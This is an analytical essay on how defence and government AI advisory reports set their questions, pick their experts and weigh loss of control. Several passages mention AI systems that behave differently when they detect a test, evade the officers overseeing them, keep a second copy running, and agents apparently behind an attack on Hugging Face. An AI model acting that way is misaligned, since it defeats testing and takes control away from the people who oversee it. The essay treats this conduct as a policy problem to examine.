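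A panel that doesn't need the customer's approval can give an unwelcome answer. In 2008 intelligence officials asked JASON whether high-frequency gravitational waves mattered to national security. JASON replied that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong" and that no threat could exist. It added that such hypothetical threats generally need independent scientific vetting. People who think the fear of runaway AI is equally baseless can fairly cite this as a precedent for asking outsiders to assess it.

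But JASON writes its reports only because the Pentagon asks and pays for them, Steven Aftergood told Motherboard. According to Ellmer's *The JASON Group*, the Pentagon refused to continue the funding in 2019, and the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons took over until January 2020. JASON later returned to the Pentagon.

Government also controls much of what the public sees. According to Nature, half to three-quarters of JASON's studies are secret. Officials classified a previously unclassified study on satellites after somebody requested it under freedom of information law. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Secret History of the JASONs* notes that the group does not publicise its membership and holds closed meetings, so outsiders can't check the members for conflicts of interest. The AI study names its briefers, but the author field on the form at the front is blank.

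The National Academies, which also advise the government on science, divide the work in a similar way. In August 2017 they held a workshop on using machines to write and evaluate intelligence analysis. Their leadership had to approve the planning committee, but the first session on the agenda was "Sponsor Remarks and Expectations", by an official from the sponsor, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

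The task for the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) was to examine whether the Air Force Test Center could test AI rigorously under operational conditions and "against realistic threats". That wording clearly covers an enemy who jams a drone. A committee could also read it to cover a system that behaves differently when it detects a test, but the wording does not require that reading.

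The Department of Defense sends the Defense Science Board its questions in a memo. The department's *Terms of Reference* (2023) for a study of generative AI states that it will need to use private companies' advances, develop its own systems and counter those of its adversaries. The board could advise on how to do this securely and reliably, but the department had already decided to do it.

### Contractors

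A contractor's customer sets the question, and the contractor usually chooses whom to ask. RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* answers a question set by Congress, in the defence act for 2019, and by the director of the Pentagon's AI centre. The full study, RAND's *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), judges the department on six dimensions, and the choice of dimensions affects which weaknesses a study can find.

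Gladstone had also influenced its customer, the State Department, before it was hired. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, he and his colleagues expected AI to advance much faster and decided that the government needed to know. They briefed officials up to the level of cabinet secretary. About a year before ChatGPT came out, they met a State Department team that took the growth of AI models seriously. That team later commissioned the study, and Gladstone won the contract.

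This history isn't necessarily sinister, since a department has to know about a danger before it can commission a study of it. But Gladstone's business was to write such reports and brief officials on AI safety, so it stood to get more work if officials thought the danger was serious. It also chose its own interviewees, many of whom Harris and his colleagues already knew, and hosted the workshops at which government experts challenged its analysis. A department could reduce the problem by paying a second firm, with no stake in the subject, to look for flaws in the draft.

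### Commissioners and witnesses

Congress gave the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence its task, and members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries picked the commissioners, who had final approval of the text. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google, and the other commissioners included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They understood how companies build and sell AI, but their companies also sold computing services to government, so they could profit from a recommendation that government adopt AI faster.

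The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* has appendices that list the organisations the commission consulted and its staff and advisers. Such lists do not show whose advice changed anything. Another appendix covers the "business challenges" between the Pentagon and technology companies.

EPIC (2020), a privacy organisation, used freedom of information law to obtain a batch of outside reports that the commission's staff had on file. One is a paper on how to design machine learning systems, including for businesses with older infrastructure. It would help a department install AI, but it is not evidence of what else the commissioners read.

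Witnesses have much less power than commissioners. A committee picks them, asks the questions and decides what to use. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on defence AI in December 2018, both witnesses were Pentagon officials. Even a witness with an independent view may have little effect. The House Intelligence Committee, for example, quoted Benjamin Buchanan on threats that fit no existing category, but then wrote about terrorists and hostile states.

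When officials issue an open call for evidence, they can't avoid an argument just by not inviting its supporters, but they still decide what to use. In 2016 the White House held four workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked the public for information. MIRI was among those who responded, and it called the resulting report "very promising".

### Borrowed staff and company access

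Institutions can also lend staff to a report. Nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, formed the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues say the writers had full discretion over the content, so the secretariat had no formal power over the conclusions. But in any large review, the people who organise the comments can affect which ones a busy writer reads carefully.

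When a company gives outsiders access to its models or records, it can set the terms of all three choices. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could both remove material from what outside investigators published about them. Some access is still much better than none, because only OpenAI had the messages its agents exchanged.

Public bodies were not in a much stronger position after the attack on Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI, and that a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The second step is more useful because investigators can later use the preserved records to check what the company chooses to say in a briefing.

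### Four reports compared

| | JASON, 2017 | US commission on AI, 2021 | Gladstone, 2024 | *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | Pentagon research office | Congress | State Department, which Gladstone had already briefed | Governments at the 2023 summit; the team narrowed it after consultation |
| Who chose the experts | JASON chose its members; a Pentagon official arranged the briefings | Members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries chose the commissioners | Gladstone chose the interviewees | Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the advisory panel |
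| Who controlled the text | JASON | The commissioners | Gladstone, after government experts challenged its work | The writers, under Bengio |
| Safety researchers | At least one of 17 briefers | Consulted ethicists and engineers | Safety staff at AI companies were among over 200 interviewees | Among the writers and senior advisers |
| Industry ties | One briefer from Google | Executives from large technology companies | Company staff among the interviewees | 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
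| Loss of control | Largely dismissed | Barely mentioned | One of two main dangers | Existing systems not yet capable |

Seven of the 17 people who briefed JASON worked for the government, nine for universities and one, Peter Norvig, for Google. Seven of the briefing titles mention general or human-level AI, but none mentions safety or control, although the Pentagon had asked about both trust and control. JASON cited Wikipedia for its definition of AGI.

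Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a leading advocate of research on how to control advanced AI, briefed JASON on the prospects for general intelligence. Another briefer, Tom Dietterich, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. That year, the association told the White House that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence. Dietterich may be one source of JASON's claim about what "most computer scientists" thought.

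The international panel is large, but its members gave "technical feedback only", and the writers decided what to do with it. The choice of scope probably mattered more than the panel did. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems. Loss of control is one of eight risks in the 2026 edition, so it is far more prominent than it would be in a general survey of AI's harms.

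### Does the mix of experts predict the conclusion?

The reports in the table seem to treat loss of control more seriously when safety researchers have a larger part in them. Safety researchers had the largest part in the two later reports, which also treated loss of control most seriously.

Four reports are far too few to rely on, however. Even if the experts had no influence, the two reports with the most safety researchers would also be the two most concerned about control one time in six, because there are six ways to pick two reports out of four. The timing of ChatGPT's release, after the first two reports and before the last two, could explain the pattern equally well. Any safety researcher might have been easier to believe by then, as might a sceptic who had changed his mind.

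The classification is also unreliable. If Russell's briefing counts as hearing from safety researchers, then JASON heard from one and still dismissed the danger. Russell and Dietterich are also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, so they contributed to reports with very different assessments of the risk.

The White House report of 2016 makes a better comparison, because officials were preparing it while JASON was hearing its briefers. The White House held its workshop on safety and control in June, the month JASON's briefings began. Both reports concluded that general AI was not close, but the White House took the long-term danger more seriously and wanted research on it. This suggests that hearing more safety researchers had some effect. But the White House had also set itself a broader task than JASON's, which was to advise the Pentagon on basic research, and that alone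 might explain why the reports differ.

### Do interested parties exaggerate the risk?

Some critics say that safety advocates exaggerate the danger to gain influence, and that AI companies do so to get rules that suit them. Large companies can afford licences and compulsory tests that might ruin a small competitor.

There is some evidence for this. Gladstone stood to benefit from official concern about its subject. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence, helped fund the survey of national security practitioners and was a partner in it. The survey report thanks the institute's Hamza Chaudhry for "invaluable support", and he calls the results a "wake up call for policymakers" in the press release from the Institute for Security and Technology. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the practitioners worried that the government's dependence on industry expertise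 exposed it to regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant for them.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that anyone did, though, and companies also have motives to play down the problem. A company that admits its agents are hard to control risks lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. In the survey's foreword, Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan accuse the AI companies of understating in public how much uncertainty they work under.

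Commercial interest also does not easily explain warnings from the companies' own staff. In August 2026 more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. A slowdown could cost many of the signatories money. They might still be wrong, and colleagues may share the same mistaken assumptions, but they were not obviously promoting their employers' products.

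Officials can avoid much of this problem by asking whether a claim depends on the word of someone who benefits from it. The probabilities that anonymous company employees gave Gladstone depend entirely on such testimony, but the evidence for the attack on Hugging Face does not, because Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the AI safety field has borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering, including "verification and validation", to support claims about AI that nobody can verify. Under the older engineering standards, many AI systems would be too unsafe and insecure for military use. Officials who accept the borrowed vocabulary without those standards may approve systems they should reject.

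This is a serious warning for a department that wants to deploy new models within 30 days. But it is an argument against loose standards, and people who fear a loss of control should welcome stricter ones. An engineer who refuses to approve a supply system until somebody can predict its behaviour would also keep out one that evades the officers overseeing it.

### Do defence bodies hear too few safety researchers?

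The opposite complaint is that defence bodies mostly consult their own officials, contractors and suppliers. The 2018 hearing fits this description, as does Nature's account of how the Pentagon picks its other scientific advisers. JASON does not, because it heard mostly from academics, though none of their briefings had "safety" or "control" in the title.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the usual experts may not be enough. The armed forces know a lot about unreliable software. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Such accidents led to decades of investment in testing, which worked reasonably well because engineers could trace the logical rules in conventional software. CNAS considers misalignment a distinct problem that the national security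 agencies need to engage with.

Engineers can't trace a trained network's behaviour in the same way, as JASON found. An expert in missile software might therefore test an AI system thoroughly for errors but never consider, as a safety researcher on the panel probably would, whether it was behaving well only because it had noticed the test.

Still, the evidence that safety researchers were excluded is patchy. The 2018 hearing was only one event, and Pentagon officials are sensible witnesses on the Pentagon's work. There were also far fewer safety researchers to invite in 2016 than there are now, and hearing from another might not have changed JASON's view of the near future. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Motherboard in 2017 that he agreed existential threats were unlikely in the near term and was more worried about autonomous weapons.

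Knowledge of misalignment is also not enough by itself. The practitioners in the 2026 survey thought basic cybersecurity failures would probably be the biggest cause of problems such as loss of control. If they are right, a panel on the army's supply system needs someone who understands why a system might try to keep a second copy running, and someone who can explain why the depot server allowed it. It also needs an officer who knows what happens to a division when the system goes down.

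The two complaints are compatible, because a defence department can hear from too few safety researchers when it writes its testing rules and still be too trusting when an AI company describes its latest model.

### Taking companies at their word

In 2017 JASON, a panel of professors, received only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics. It could learn most of what it needed from these and from published research, but it found that cutting-edge AI research was increasingly possible only for large organisations with huge datasets and enough chips. It advised the Pentagon to keep a group of knowledgeable programme officers so that the department could be a "smart buyer".

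The practitioners surveyed in 2026 thought the government still lacked the means to check what it was buying. They cited long-standing underinvestment in testing, no independent evaluation and no reliable way to measure the most advanced models. The report concludes that without its own benchmarks, the government must take companies' claims "on faith rather than measurement". One respondent described policymakers as badly equipped to tell hype from technical reality.

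A government that can't test a model can't tell whether a company is exaggerating the model's dangers to win favourable rules or playing them down to win a contract. Choosing more independent advisers solves only part of the problem, because a professor with no ties to industry still can't inspect a model that its developer keeps private.

Survey answers can't prove that no agency has the necessary skill, and Britain and the United States both have government bodies that test models. But American testing depends heavily on companies' consent, and the government has reportedly told its testers to stop publishing their reports.

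The group that wrote *Global Trends* was abolished in 2025, which also reduced the supply of public analysis. The Pentagon's new committee on AGI consists of the department's own leaders and experts. They may know a lot about military needs, but they will depend on the companies to learn what the most advanced models can do unless they get the power and staff to run their own tests.
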